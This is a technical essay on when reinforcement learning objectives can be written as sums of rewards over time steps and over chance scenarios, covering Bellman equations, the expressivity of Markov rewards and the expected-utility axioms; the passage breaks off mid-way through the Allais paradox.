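# When a reward can be a sum: additive rewards across time steps and scenarios

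## The two sums in a reinforcement learning objective

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from numerical scores, called *rewards*. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Engineers use it to build game-playing systems, control robots and train language models. The standard objective combines these rewards with two sums. One adds the rewards over the steps of a run, and the other averages the resulting totals over the different ways chance may turn out. Economists and decision theorists have long argued about when a formula like this can represent what a person wants.

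For a robot in a maze, the *state* is the situation it is in, here its position, and the *actions* are moves north, south, east and west. After each action the robot is in a new state and receives a *reward*, a single number that may be negative. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) suggests a reward of −1 per time step for such a maze, which gives the shortest way out the highest total. It also describes a sparser scheme, with +100 for finding the goal and −10 for hitting an obstacle. If these rewards are simply added, any route that reaches the goal without hitting an obstacle totals 100, whether it takes seven steps or seven hundred.

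A *policy* is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. A *trajectory*, which some papers call a history, is the full sequence of situations and actions in one run. The *return* is the sum of the rewards along a trajectory.

A *Markov decision process*, or MDP, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities of each next state given the current state and action, and a rule that assigns rewards. "Markov" means that the probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there. A *Markov reward* likewise depends only on the current step. If the past matters, for example because a door opens only for a robot that has picked up a key, the designer has to include "has the key" in the state.

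Most objectives also include a *discount factor*, written $\gamma$, which multiplies all rewards after a given step. With a constant factor of 0.9, a reward counts in full at the first step, at 0.9 of its value at the second and at 0.81 at the third. Tasks with no natural end need discounting or something similar, because a reward of 1 per step forever has an infinite undiscounted total, while with a factor of 0.9 it adds up to 10. The factor can also vary from step to step. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) uses this more general version, which multiplies each reward by the factors from all earlier steps. A factor of 1 at every step gives the undiscounted total, a constant factor between 0 and 1 gives ordinary discounting, and a factor of 0 removes all later rewards, as when a game ends.

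### Scenarios as rows, steps as columns

Some things are outside the robot's control, such as whether its wheels slip or somebody has left a box in the corridor. A *scenario* is one way all such things could turn out, and each scenario has a probability. The policy and the scenario together determine the trajectory. (If the policy makes random choices, their outcomes can count as part of the scenario.) Changing the policy therefore changes the rewards in each scenario but not the scenarios' probabilities.

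With $p(\omega)$ for the probability of scenario $\omega$, and $r_t(\omega, \pi)$ for the reward at step $t$ when the agent follows policy $\pi$ in that scenario, the objective is

$$J(\pi) = \sum_{\omega} p(\omega) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \gamma^{\,t-1}\, r_t(\omega, \pi).$$

The inner sum is the return in one scenario. The outer sum averages the returns, weighted by each scenario's probability, to give the *expected* return. Training searches for a policy that maximizes $J$.

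The rewards form a grid, with a row for each scenario and a column for each time step. For example, a fair coin might decide whether the agent gets 4 and then 2 (heads) or 0 and then 6 (tails).

| Scenario | Probability | Step 1 | Step 2 | Return, no discount | Return, second step at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.5 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| Tails | 0.5 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Mean | | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |

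Without discounting, both rows total 6, so the mean return is 6. With a discount factor of 0.5 on the second step, the return is 4 + 0.5 × 2 = 5 for heads and 0 + 0.5 × 6 = 3 for tails, so the mean is 4. Heads now has the higher return because all of the reward for tails comes on the second step.

Averaging each column first gives the same answers. The mean reward is 2 at the first step and 4 at the second, so the objective is 2 + 4 = 6 without the discount and 2 + 0.5 × 4 = 4 with it. The objective therefore depends on the grid only through the mean reward at each step.

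### Why the form is convenient

Long problems have an enormous number of trajectories. With two actions and two chance outcomes at every step, there are about 1.1 trillion possible trajectories over 20 steps. The double sum makes it unnecessary to list them.

Write $v(s)$ for the expected return from state $s$ onwards under some fixed policy, $R$ for the next reward and $G'$ for the return from the state after that. (In a problem with a deadline, the number of steps left is part of the state.) Then

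$$v(s) = \mathbb{E}[R + \gamma G' \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s] + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}[G' \mid s] = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s] + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s)\, v(s').$$

The first equality holds because the return is the sum of the next reward and the discounted remainder. The second holds because the mean of a sum is the sum of the means, even when $R$ and $G'$ are correlated. The third uses the Markov property. Once the next state $s'$ is known, the earlier steps carry no further information about what follows, so the expected remainder is the value of $s'$, averaged over the possible next states.

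This is the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman. When the agent also has to choose, the equation for the best achievable value $v^*$ is

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \Big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, v^*(s') \Big],$$

where $r(s,a)$ is the expected reward for action $a$ in state $s$. A problem of any length becomes a collection of one-step problems. In each state, compare the actions by immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever they lead. With 100 states and 20 steps, that is 2,000 small comparisons in place of a trillion trajectories.

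*Dynamic Programming* (Sargent and Stachurski, 2024) introduces the method with a job seeker whose working life lasts two periods. The job seeker receives a wage offer and can either accept it for both periods or reject it, live on unemployment compensation for one period and then receive a new offer. To illustrate the solution with invented numbers, suppose compensation is 10, offers of 8, 12 and 20 are equally likely, and the discount factor is 0.9.

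Someone still unemployed in the second period takes the larger of the offer and the compensation, and so gets 10, 12 or 20, which averages 14. In the first period, turning the offer down is therefore worth 10 + 0.9 × 14 = 22.6. Accepting a wage $w$ is worth $w + 0.9w$, which is 15.2 for an offer of 8 and 22.8 for an offer of 12. The job seeker should refuse 8 and (only just) accept 12. The whole second period entered the first decision as one number, 14. Sargent and Stachurski point out that the calculation assumes a worker who cares about expected values, and they discuss how to weaken that assumption in later chapters.

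Many reasonable objectives do not split this way. Suppose the agent should maximise the probability that its total reward is at least 5. If its first reward was 4, it needs only 1 more and a safe action may be best, but in the same state after a first reward of 0, it needs 5 more and may have to gamble. A single value for that state cannot guide both decisions. The designer would have to include the reward collected so far in the state, which would increase the number of states.

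The method is already hard to apply when there are many states. Sargent and Stachurski give the example of a bookseller who stocks between 0 and 10 copies of each of 100 titles, which makes $11^{100}$ possible inventories, far more than there are atoms in the known universe. The Bellman equation makes long problems manageable, but much of the work in practical reinforcement learning goes into approximating values when there are too many states to visit.

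### Where the form came from

The sum over time has a pedigree in economics. In 1937 Paul Samuelson published a short article, "A Note on Measurement of Utility", which contained what economists now call the discounted utility model. Frederick, Loewenstein and O'Donoghue (2002), in *Time Discounting and Time Preference*, write its discrete version as

$$U_t = \sum_{k=0}^{T-t} \left(\frac{1}{1+\rho}\right)^{k} u(c_{t+k}),$$

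where $c_{t+k}$ is consumption $k$ periods from now, $u$ is the well-being it brings in that period, and $\rho$ is the person's rate of discount. Put rewards in place of $u(c_{t+k})$ and $\gamma$ in place of $1/(1+\rho)$, and this is the return. There is no chance in the formula. Samuelson's consumer faces a single row of the grid, and the averaging over rows comes from a separate body of work, expected utility theory.

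*Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility* (Fievet, 2021) argues from a close reading that Samuelson's article was meant to measure utility rather than to explain choices over time. What people buy at given prices shows how they rank bundles of goods, but not how much better one bundle is than another. To measure how much better, Samuelson imagined a person with a fixed sum of money to spend over a period, with interest on whatever remained unspent. If the person maximises a discounted sum of utilities, an observer who knows both the interest rate and the discount rate can work out the shape of the utility function from the pattern of spending. The sum over time was a step in this procedure. Samuelson needed utilities at different dates to add up because otherwise the spending pattern would not have determined the function.

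In a passage that Fievet quotes, Samuelson called it "completely arbitrary" to assume that anyone maximises such a sum, since it requires satisfaction at each instant to depend only on consumption at that instant. He also disavowed any link between utility in this sense and welfare. In 1952 he gave the example that how much wine a person drank yesterday, and expects to drink tomorrow, can be expected to affect how they trade off wine against milk today. Frederick and colleagues add that the model cannot represent a preference for steady well-being over fluctuating well-being with the same discounted total. Economists still adopted the model almost at once, which the review attributes to its simplicity and its resemblance to the compound interest formula rather than to any evidence that it was right. Tjalling Koopmans's derivation of the model from axioms in 1960 added to its prestige.

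Bellman's reasons were also practical. *Rethinking the Discount Factor in Reinforcement Learning* (Pitis, 2019) notes that his 1957 study of the Markov decision process arose from an equipment replacement problem. The double sum is fairly easy to defend for such a problem, because the rewards are amounts of money, which add across years, the interest rate supplies the discount, and a firm with many machines that fail independently has good reason to look at averages. These reasons don't automatically apply to a robot that should be careful around people, or to a language model that should be helpful.

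In reinforcement learning, the general claim is explicit in the *reward hypothesis*, which Bowling and colleagues trace to the computer scientist Richard Sutton in 2004. According to the hypothesis, any "goals and purposes" an agent might have amount to maximising a single quantity. That quantity is the expected value of the cumulative sum of the rewards, where each reward is one number that the agent receives. The expected value is the sum across scenarios, and the cumulative sum is the one across time. The hypothesis is still a normal starting point for teaching, and *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* opens its chapter on MDPs with it. Researchers in the field have also criticised it, and *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) lists it as one of the three.

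Success on games and similar tasks does not settle the matter, because those tasks come with a score. Pitis observed in 2019 that nobody had established that the MDP, with its fixed discount, suits general purposes such as modelling human preferences. Bowling and colleagues later worked out exactly which conditions a set of preferences must meet for the hypothesis to hold, so it is now possible to check a goal against them. Abel and Ho (2026) similarly argue in *The syntax and semantics of goals* that much of this history has to do with what rewards make easy to compute, and little to do with what rewards can express. That seems right, and it means that being able to solve the Bellman equation for an objective is no evidence that the objective is a good one, since the equation works just as well with a badly chosen reward.

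Anyone who writes down such an objective therefore has to ask whether adding along each row suits the goal, whether averaging over the rows does, and whether doing both does. The coin grid shows why the last question matters. If we swap the two second-step rewards, heads pays 4 and then 6, while tails pays 0 and then 2. The column means don't change, so the objective is still 6, or 4 with the discount. But the agent used to collect 6 however the coin landed, and now it collects either 10 or 2. A cautious person could rank outcomes that are certain by their totals, and gambles by expected utility, and still strongly prefer the first grid. Using both sums loses that preference here, and rescoring the individual steps can't restore it, because each column still holds the same two numbers.

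## Deciding what the reward has to reproduce

Whether a reward can express a goal depends on how much of the goal the reward has to reproduce. A designer might only need the highest-scoring policy to be a good one. A more demanding designer might also want the reward to rank the bad policies correctly, or to rank lotteries correctly in environments nobody has tried yet. Here and in the table below, an *environment* is an MDP without its rewards, and a *lottery* is a probability distribution over trajectories.

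| Target | What the designer states | What the reward must do |
|---|---|---|
| One optimal policy | A single policy | Give no other policy a higher expected return |
| A set of acceptable policies | Which policies will do | Give each of them a higher expected return than every other policy |
| A ranking of policies | Which of two policies is better, in one environment | Put their expected returns in the same order |
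| A ranking of trajectories | Which of two runs is better | Put their returns in the same order |
| A ranking of lotteries | Which of two lotteries is better | Put their expected returns in the same order |

### A single policy is easy

A reward can make any deterministic policy optimal if the policy depends only on the current state. The reward is +1 when the agent takes that policy's action and −1 otherwise. Following the policy then yields the maximum reward of 1 at every step, so no other policy can do better. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, therefore call the problem "rather trivial" when the target is a single policy of this kind.

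This reward isn't much use, since anyone who can write it already knows what to do in every state. It also doesn't work for policies that have to be random. Skalse and Abate point out that no Markov reward makes "play rock, paper and scissors with equal probability" the only optimal policy, because if that mixture is optimal, so is playing rock every time.

They show that a reward can make exactly a chosen set of policies optimal if and only if the designer can list the allowed actions for each state separately and accepts every policy that keeps to the list. A reward of 0 for listed actions and −1 for all others then works. "Always go in the same direction" fails the condition because north and east would both have to be on the list in every state, which would also make a policy that zigzags between them optimal.

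### Two tasks that no Markov reward expresses

In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) imagine a designer, Alice, who must convey a task to a learning agent, Bob, through a Markov reward. Alice can define the task as a set of acceptable policies, a partial ordering of policies, or a partial ordering of trajectories of some fixed length. A partial ordering may leave some pairs uncompared. An ordering of trajectories could describe a task with a fallback, such as reaching the goal safely in under thirty steps or, failing that, reaching a subgoal in under twenty. For each of the three kinds of task, Abel and colleagues found a case that no Markov reward can express.

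In one counterexample, there are two states and two actions, A and B, and Bob never reaches the second state. Alice accepts only the policy that takes B in the first state and A in the second. A policy that takes B in both states produces the same runs, so it has the same return under any reward. The +1/−1 reward still makes Alice's policy optimal, but no reward can make it the only optimal one.

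In the other counterexample, Alice wants Bob to act differently in the two states. Suppose he visits each state once. Write $x_A$ and $x_B$ for the rewards for the two actions in the first state, and $y_A$ and $y_B$ for the rewards in the second, with any discount already included. The acceptable policies, AB and BA, have returns $x_A + y_B$ and $x_B + y_A$. The unacceptable ones, AA and BB, have returns $x_A + y_A$ and $x_B + y_B$. But

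$$(x_A + y_B) + (x_B + y_A) = (x_A + y_A) + (x_B + y_B),$$

so AB and BA cannot both beat AA and BB. Abel and colleagues note that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help.

Weakening the requirement sometimes lets a reward express a task that it otherwise couldn't. Suppose Alice accepts AA, AB and BA, and rejects only BB. If she requires all the acceptable policies to have the same return, the equation gives BB that return too. If she only requires each of them to have a higher return than BB, she can set the reward to 1 for A and 0 for B in both states. Without discounting, the returns are then 2 for AA, 1 for AB and BA, and 0 for BB.

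Bowling and colleagues later identified which of their assumptions each counterexample violates. The unreached-state task violates the assumption that preferences between policies come from preferences between the histories those policies produce. Under that assumption, policies with identical histories must tie. The act-differently task violates the axiom about time in their theorem. That axiom implies *memorylessness*, meaning that the past never changes the ranking of possible futures. Alice's ranking does change, because she wants B in the second state after A in the first, and A in the second after B in the first.

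The unreached-state task therefore seems a weak objection to rewards. If Alice cares what Bob would do in that state, she presumably thinks he might end up there, and she can start some training runs there. The act-differently task is a real limit on Markov rewards with the given states, but Alice can get around it by adding Bob's first action to the state. "Second state after A" and "second state after B" are then separate states, and each can have its own reward. For "always go in the same direction", the same change takes about four times as many states.

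### How often tasks fail

A linear program can efficiently check whether any reward reproduces a particular task. Each policy has an expected discounted number of times it takes each action in each state, and its expected return is the sum of these counts, each multiplied by the corresponding reward. A requirement that one policy have a higher expected return than another is therefore a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. The program either finds rewards that satisfy all the inequalities or shows that none exist. Its running time is polynomial in the size of the task's description, but that description can be enormous. With 3 actions and 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic policies, so writing down the full ranking is impractical.

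The proof behind the method for acceptable sets also gives a test one can do by hand. Any policy can be turned into an optimal one by changing its action in one state at a time, without lowering its return at any step. If the starting policy is acceptable, so is every policy along the way. Any two policies in the set must therefore be connected by a chain of acceptable policies, each differing from the next in a single state. AB and BA differ in both states, and the only policies between them are AA and BB, which Alice rejects, so her set fails the test.

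Abel and colleagues used their linear program to estimate how often randomly chosen tasks are expressible. Their standard environment had four states, three actions, random transition probabilities and a discount factor of 0.95, and their standard task was a set of two acceptable policies. They varied six features one at a time, including the number of states, the size of the set and how much the acceptable policies differed from one another. They drew 200 random sets for each data point. In nearly every setting, rewards could express some of the sets but not all. The expressible share fell as the sets grew larger and as their policies became less alike. It was higher when the acceptable policies only had to beat the others than when they also had to tie with one another.

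They take this as evidence that inexpressible tasks are not just contrived corner cases. That is right for random tasks, but it is weak evidence about the tasks people set. The standard environment has 81 deterministic policies, and only 8 of the other 80 differ from a given policy in exactly one state, so by the chain test at most a tenth of random pairs can be expressible. Real instructions are often closer to "any of these actions is fine here", which a reward can always express.

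### Why the order below the optimum matters

Skalse and Abate require a reward to rank all policies correctly, mainly because training on a hard problem usually stops at an imperfect policy. In robotics, for example, finding the global optimum is typically not feasible.

A small grid with a goal and a fire illustrates the problem. Suppose the goal is five moves from the start and the fire is four, a run ends at either one or after ten steps, and there is no discounting. Here are three possible rewards:

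| Policy | +1 at goal | +1 at goal, −1 in fire | +10 at goal, −1 per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the goal in 5 moves | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Stay at the start | 0 | 0 | −10 |
| Walk into the fire in 4 moves | 0 | −1 | −4 |

Going straight to the goal is optimal under all three rewards, so a designer who checked only the optimal policy would miss the problem with two of them. The reward in the first column makes the fire no worse than waiting, and the one in the last column makes it better than waiting. An agent that has not yet found the goal would learn to end the run in the fire.

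Abel and colleagues ran a learning experiment in a grid like this one, where the agent slipped sideways on 35% of its moves. They counted two policies as acceptable. Both are so cautious that, next to the fire, the agent steers at right angles to it and relies on slips to make progress. A standard learning algorithm quickly found an acceptable policy when it used a reward that the linear program had built for these policies. With the usual +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, it settled slightly short of a full match, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

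Asking for a full ranking rules out many goals. Suppose a designer has several scores for a policy, such as speed and safety, each given by its own reward, and a rule for combining them. Skalse and Abate prove that if any single Markov reward reproduces the resulting ranking of policies, then a weighted sum of the separate rewards does too. So, except in degenerate cases, no single Markov reward reproduces the ranking given by a rule such as "maximise the worst score" or "make it safe enough, then as fast as possible". If the best policy under such a rule is deterministic and looks only at the current state, the +1/−1 reward still makes it optimal, but no single reward can reproduce the order of all the other policies. Most designers probably don't need a full ranking, only the right order among the policies that training might plausibly produce.

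A ranking of trajectories leaves out something else, namely how to trade them off when the outcome is uncertain. Skalse and Abate give the example of preferring a certain 5 to an even chance of 11 or 0. The gamble has the higher mean, 5.5. Rescoring the best trajectory as 9 keeps all three in the same order but lowers the gamble's mean to 4.5, so the certain 5 wins. Anyone who cares about risk therefore has to state preferences between lotteries. (They also prove that Markov rewards generally can't carry out such a rescoring across all trajectories.)

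### One environment or all of them

A ranking of policies applies to one environment, because the same policy can have different results in another. Abel and colleagues prove that two environments can each have a reward that expresses a task, even though no single reward expresses it in both. In their example, Bob first moves at random to one of two states, which we can call Left and Right. Alice wants him to take action 1 in Left and action 2 in Right. In one environment, action 1 means "stay" and action 2 means "switch", so Bob ends up in Left and stays there if he follows Alice's policy. A reward of +1 for being in Left and −1 for being in Right makes that policy optimal. In the other environment, the two actions have swapped effects, so Bob ends up in Right under the same policy and the reward has to favor Right instead.

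The proof covers only rewards that depend on the state, although they suspect that similar cases exist for other rewards. In this example, a reward on actions would work in both environments if it gave +1 for action 1 in Left and for action 2 in Right, but this is the trivial construction again. If Alice chose those actions because she wanted Bob in Left, this reward would keep him in Right after the swap, whereas a reward for being in Left would lead him to learn new actions. So a designer has to know whether the goal is about results or about the actions themselves.

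Some goals are about what the agent *could* do. Skalse and Abate discuss the instruction "you should always be *able* to return to the start state". If the designer knows the environment, they can work out which moves leave a way back and write an ordinary reward based on that. No single reward works in every environment, because the same move may be reversible in one and irreversible in another.

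The problem is worse when the reward comes from data. *Inverse reinforcement learning* infers a reward from demonstrations of good behaviour, and many rewards usually fit the same demonstrations. In the Left–Right example, Bob's behaviour before the swap fits both the reward on states and the reward on actions. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that, for a wide class of models of the demonstrator, a reward learned under one set of transition probabilities isn't guaranteed to have the right optimal policies under another, even a very similar one. Changing the discount factor causes the same problem.

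Demonstrations from several environments can narrow the choice of reward. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) studies experts who pursue the same reward under different transition laws. In that paper, a learned reward is transferable if the behaviour it makes optimal stays nearly optimal for the true reward across a set of such laws. Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cycle through the available environments to get a first estimate, then choose further ones to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In their experiments, this significantly reduced the number of demonstrations needed. A designer who writes the reward by hand and can list the environments in advance has an easier job, because they can put the inequalities for all of them into one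 linear program.

### Other ways to write an objective

If no Markov reward fits the target, the designer can add to the state or change the form of the objective. In *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning*, Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 forms. For each of the 289 ordered pairs, they determined whether one form can express every policy ranking the other can, in every environment. They found no practical form that can express everything the others can. Each of the following five can express a task that the other four cannot.

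| Form | How it scores a policy | A limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Limit average reward | Average reward per step in the long run | Ignores differences that occur only early on |
| Linear temporal logic | Probability that a run satisfies a formula built from terms such as "always" and "until" | Each run only passes or fails |
| Reward machine | Discounted reward, with a finite memory that can change the reward rule | Tiny changes to a policy can only change its score slightly |
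| Regularised reward | Discounted reward, plus a term for how the policy spreads its probability over actions | No memory of earlier steps |
| Outer nonlinear reward | A function of the expected return | Policies with equal expected returns always tie |

Reward machines, regularised rewards and outer nonlinear rewards include ordinary discounted rewards as a special case. Limit averages and temporal logic do not, so a designer who switches to them can no longer express some objectives that discounted rewards can. For instance, temporal logic can't strictly rank three deterministic policies in a deterministic environment.

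Another option is to use several rewards and set a floor on the expected total of each. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (Miura, 2023) extends the work on acceptable sets to rewards with several dimensions, which can pick out sets that no single reward can. In the act-differently task, one reward could count uses of A and another uses of B, with both floors set at 1. AB and BA then pass, and AA and BB fail. But a policy that chooses A or B with equal probability in each state also passes, even though half its runs repeat an action, because the floors apply only to averages.

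More expressive forms are not automatically better. Subramani and colleagues did not measure how hard each form is to optimise, and they suspect that the most expressive ones are intractable in general. They also compare the forms only for policies that depend on the current state alone, and only for constant discount factors. It also isn't clear that designers should want all the extra rankings. For example, an outer nonlinear reward can express "make this happen with probability at least one half, and don't care about anything above that". A designer who judges policies only by their lotteries and accepts the standard axioms of expected utility will never have that preference. If there are finitely many possible trajectories, the expected value of some score for whole trajectories can always represent such a designer's preferences, though that score may not split into a sum over steps.

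### Choosing the target

1. Write down some comparisons you are sure of, between whole runs and between gambles over runs. Include bad and mediocre runs as well as good ones.
2. If the environment is fixed and small enough to solve exactly, aim for one optimal policy or an acceptable set. Check whether you can state the set as a list of allowed actions for each state.
3. If training will stop short of the optimum, aim for a ranking of the policies it might plausibly produce. Test your comparisons with the linear program on a small version of the problem.
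4. If the environment may change, or if risk matters, aim for a ranking of lotteries. Reward results rather than actions, unless the actions themselves matter.
5. If a comparison fails, find out why. When the two policies always produce the same runs, drop the comparison or start some runs in the state where they differ. When the right choice depends on the past, add the relevant part of the past to the state. Change the form of the objective only if neither repair works.

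## Justifying the sum across scenarios

To make a reward rank lotteries correctly, a designer cannot write down the whole ranking, because even three trajectories can be mixed in infinitely many ways. In 1947 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem that makes writing it down unnecessary. If a person's preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms, then each outcome can be assigned a number, its *utility*, such that the person always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The outcomes can be anything, including whole trajectories.

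### One number per trajectory

$A \succsim B$ means that the designer likes lottery $A$ at least as much as lottery $B$, and $A \sim B$ means that the designer is indifferent between them. The mixture $pA + (1-p)C$ gives $A$ with probability $p$ and $C$ otherwise.

| Axiom | Condition on all lotteries $A$, $B$ and $C$ |
|---|---|
| Completeness | $A \succsim B$ or $B \succsim A$, or both |
| Transitivity | If $A \succsim B$ and $B \succsim C$, then $A \succsim C$ |
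| Continuity | If $A \succsim B \succsim C$, then $pA + (1-p)C \sim B$ for some probability $p$ |
| Independence | $A \succsim B$ exactly when $pA + (1-p)C \succsim pB + (1-p)C$, for any $p$ strictly between 0 and 1 |

Completeness allows indifference between two options but not a refusal to compare them. Bowling and colleagues contrast someone who would be equally happy with an apple or a banana with someone who has no way to weigh justice against mercy.

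Suppose a delivery robot has three possible trajectories: the parcel arrives on time, arrives late, or breaks. The designer prefers them in that order. The best trajectory is assigned a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. To find the utility of a late delivery, the designer compares it with a gamble between the other two trajectories. Continuity guarantees that some odds make the designer indifferent between the gamble and a certain late delivery. If those odds give a 0.8 chance of on-time delivery, the late delivery has a utility of 0.8. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh, 2022) builds utilities for four outcomes in the same way.

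Now the designer has to choose between two routes.

| Route | On time | Late | Broken | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.74 |
| Long | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.76 |

The last column follows from independence, which lets the designer replace "late" in each lottery with the gamble they consider equally good. On the short route, the chance of on-time delivery becomes 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.74, and the remaining 0.26 is breakage. On the long route, the chance of on-time delivery becomes 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.76. Both lotteries now include a 0.74 chance of on-time delivery and a 0.24 chance of breakage. They differ only in the remaining 0.02, which is on-time delivery on the long route and breakage on the short one. Independence also lets the designer ignore the shared part, so the long route is better. The probability-weighted sum is the chance of the best outcome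 after all the replacements.

If the designer had been indifferent at 0.5, the short route would have won by 0.65 to 0.55.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so utilities of 5, 3 and −5 would represent the same preferences as 1, 0.8 and 0. But the gap between late and broken is always four times the gap between on time and late. These numbers already reflect the designer's attitude to risk, because they come from choices between gambles. Someone who averages profits instead is assuming that their utility is proportional to profit, which the theorem does not establish and which is often false.

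The axioms also don't determine which outcomes anyone should like, so a designer who prefers broken parcels can satisfy all four. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the field as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside questions about appropriate desires.

### No restriction on time

This theorem assigns one utility to each whole trajectory, and the utilities of two trajectories can be unrelated even if they share most of their steps. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh give the example of an agent that can reach the same state by two paths and then continue in either of two ways. The four axioms alone allow any ordering of the four resulting trajectories. The designer may want one continuation after the first path and the other after the second, so the best policy may have to depend on the entire past.

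Such a utility can still be written as a sum of rewards. Bowling and colleagues define the reward for a step as the change in utility when that step extends the history. If the utility of the run so far goes from 0 to 0.3, then 0.2, then 0.8, the rewards are 0.3, −0.1 and 0.6, and they add up to 0.8. This always works, but the reward may depend on everything that has happened, so each trajectory may need its own utility.

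The cautious person in the earlier coin example can also satisfy all four axioms. In the first grid, the coin gives either 4 then 2 or 0 then 6. In the second, it gives either 4 then 6 or 0 then 2. Suppose the person assigns a utility of 0.8 to both trajectories in the first grid, and utilities of 1 and 0.2 to those in the second. The first grid has an expected utility of 0.8 and the second 0.6, so averaging over scenarios allows a preference for the safer grid. Requiring each trajectory's utility to also be a sum over its steps rules out that preference, and this requirement needs a separate axiom.

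### When nobody supplies the probabilities

Unlike von Neumann and Morgenstern's lotteries, many decisions don't come with known probabilities. In an example from Thoma, a person considers living on a boat but doesn't know whether it is seaworthy. The problem can be written as a matrix with a row for each action, a column for each state of the world and an outcome in each cell.

*On rereading Savage* (2021) describes two lines of work that led to a theory of such choices. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti started with money as the measure of utility and derived a person's probabilities from the bets that person would accept, while von Neumann and Morgenstern derived utilities. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage derived probabilities and utilities together from preferences between *acts*, which assign a consequence to every state of the world. In reinforcement learning terms, Savage's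 states of the world are scenarios, and a policy is an act because it leads to one trajectory in each scenario.

Savage motivated his theory with a businessman who is thinking of buying a property before a presidential election. The businessman would buy if he knew the Democrat would win, and he would also buy if he knew the Republican would win. He concludes that he should buy now. Savage called this the *sure-thing principle*. Baccelli and Hartmann (2023), in *The Sure-Thing Principle*, point out that Savage left it informal and used it to motivate several formal postulates. The one that most decision theorists now call by that name is his second postulate, P2. Write $f_E h$ for the act that has the results of $f$ if event $E$ happens and the results of $h$ if it doesn't. Then

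$$f_E h \succsim g_E h \iff f_E h' \succsim g_E h'.$$

For instance, if two policies differ only when someone has left a box in the corridor, what they both do when the corridor is clear cannot affect which is better. Baccelli and Hartmann prove that P2 is equivalent to a form of case-by-case reasoning. We divide the scenarios into cases and compare $f$ with $g$ in one case at a time, holding everything outside that case fixed. If $f$ is at least as good as $g$ in every case, it is at least as good overall.

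This property, *separability* across scenarios, is the source of the sum in Savage's approach. If at least three scenarios matter and preferences are suitably continuous, separability implies that the value of a policy is a sum with one term per scenario. Savage needed further postulates to show that each term is a probability multiplied by a common utility. One of them, P3, requires the ranking of consequences to be the same whatever event occurs, except for events the person treats as impossible. Someone who prefers an umbrella to a sun hat in the rain and the reverse in sunshine violates P3 but, as Baccelli and Hartmann note, can still satisfy P2.

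### A reward can absorb a probability

If utility may differ by scenario, the value of a policy $\pi$ is

$$\sum_\omega p(\omega)\, u(\omega, \tau_\omega) = \sum_\omega q(\omega) \left[\frac{p(\omega)}{q(\omega)}\, u(\omega, \tau_\omega)\right],$$

where $\tau_\omega$ is the trajectory that $\pi$ produces in scenario $\omega$, and $q$ is any other set of probabilities that gives every scenario a positive chance. The two sides are equal for every policy. Choices between policies therefore reveal only the product of probability and utility in each scenario (up to a common scale, and apart from constants that no policy affects).

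Suppose one designer thinks a warehouse robot is equally likely to work a day shift or a night shift, but gives results at night three times the weight. Another thinks night shifts are three times as likely as day shifts and gives results on both the same weight. Multiplying probability by weight gives 0.5 for day and 1.5 for night for the first designer, and 0.25 and 0.75 for the second. The ratio is the same, so the two designers rank every pair of policies the same way. Both also satisfy P3, because each ranks results the same way on both shifts. Savage's theorem would assign both designers a 0.75 probability of a night shift, because it uses one utility function for all scenarios. Finding out that they disagree would require evidence other than their choices, such as their answers when asked how often the robot works at night.

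If emergencies make up 1% of real runs but half of the simulated ones, multiplying all rewards in emergencies by 0.02 and all other rewards by 1.98 restores the original objective exactly. An engineer who skips this correction trains the robot as if emergencies mattered 99 times as much, relative to ordinary runs, as they do in the original objective. That may be what the engineer wants, but it should be a deliberate choice. The mix of prompts in a language model's training set similarly affects how much each kind of prompt counts.

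### Is independence reasonable?

Independence is the axiom people dispute most often. Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh defend it by treating a mixture as a two-stage process, in which a coin toss decides whether a person gets $C$ or the lottery they have chosen, either $A$ or $B$. Suppose the coin has already landed but nobody has looked at it. If it came up for $C$, the choice between $A$ and $B$ makes no difference. Otherwise, the person gets the lottery they chose, so they should choose the one they prefer. The possibility of getting $C$ therefore shouldn't affect the choice.

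The economist Maurice Allais published the best-known counterexample in 1953. In the version below, the prize depends on a draw from 100 numbered tickets, and the amounts come from *Decision Theory FAQ*.

| Option | Tickets 1–33 | Ticket 34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1A | $24,000 | $24,000 | $24,000 |
| 1B | $27,000 | $0 | $24,000 |
| 2A | $24,000 | $24,000 | $0 |
| 2B | $27,000 | $0 | $0 |

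Many people prefer 1A to 1B, because it makes them certain of $24,000, and 2B to 2A, because 33% and 34% feel about the same and $27,000 is more. No utilities fit both choices. The last column is the same for 1A and 1B, so it cancels, and preferring 1A means that

$$0.34\,u(24{,}000) > 0.33\,u(27{,}000) + 0.01\,u(0).$$

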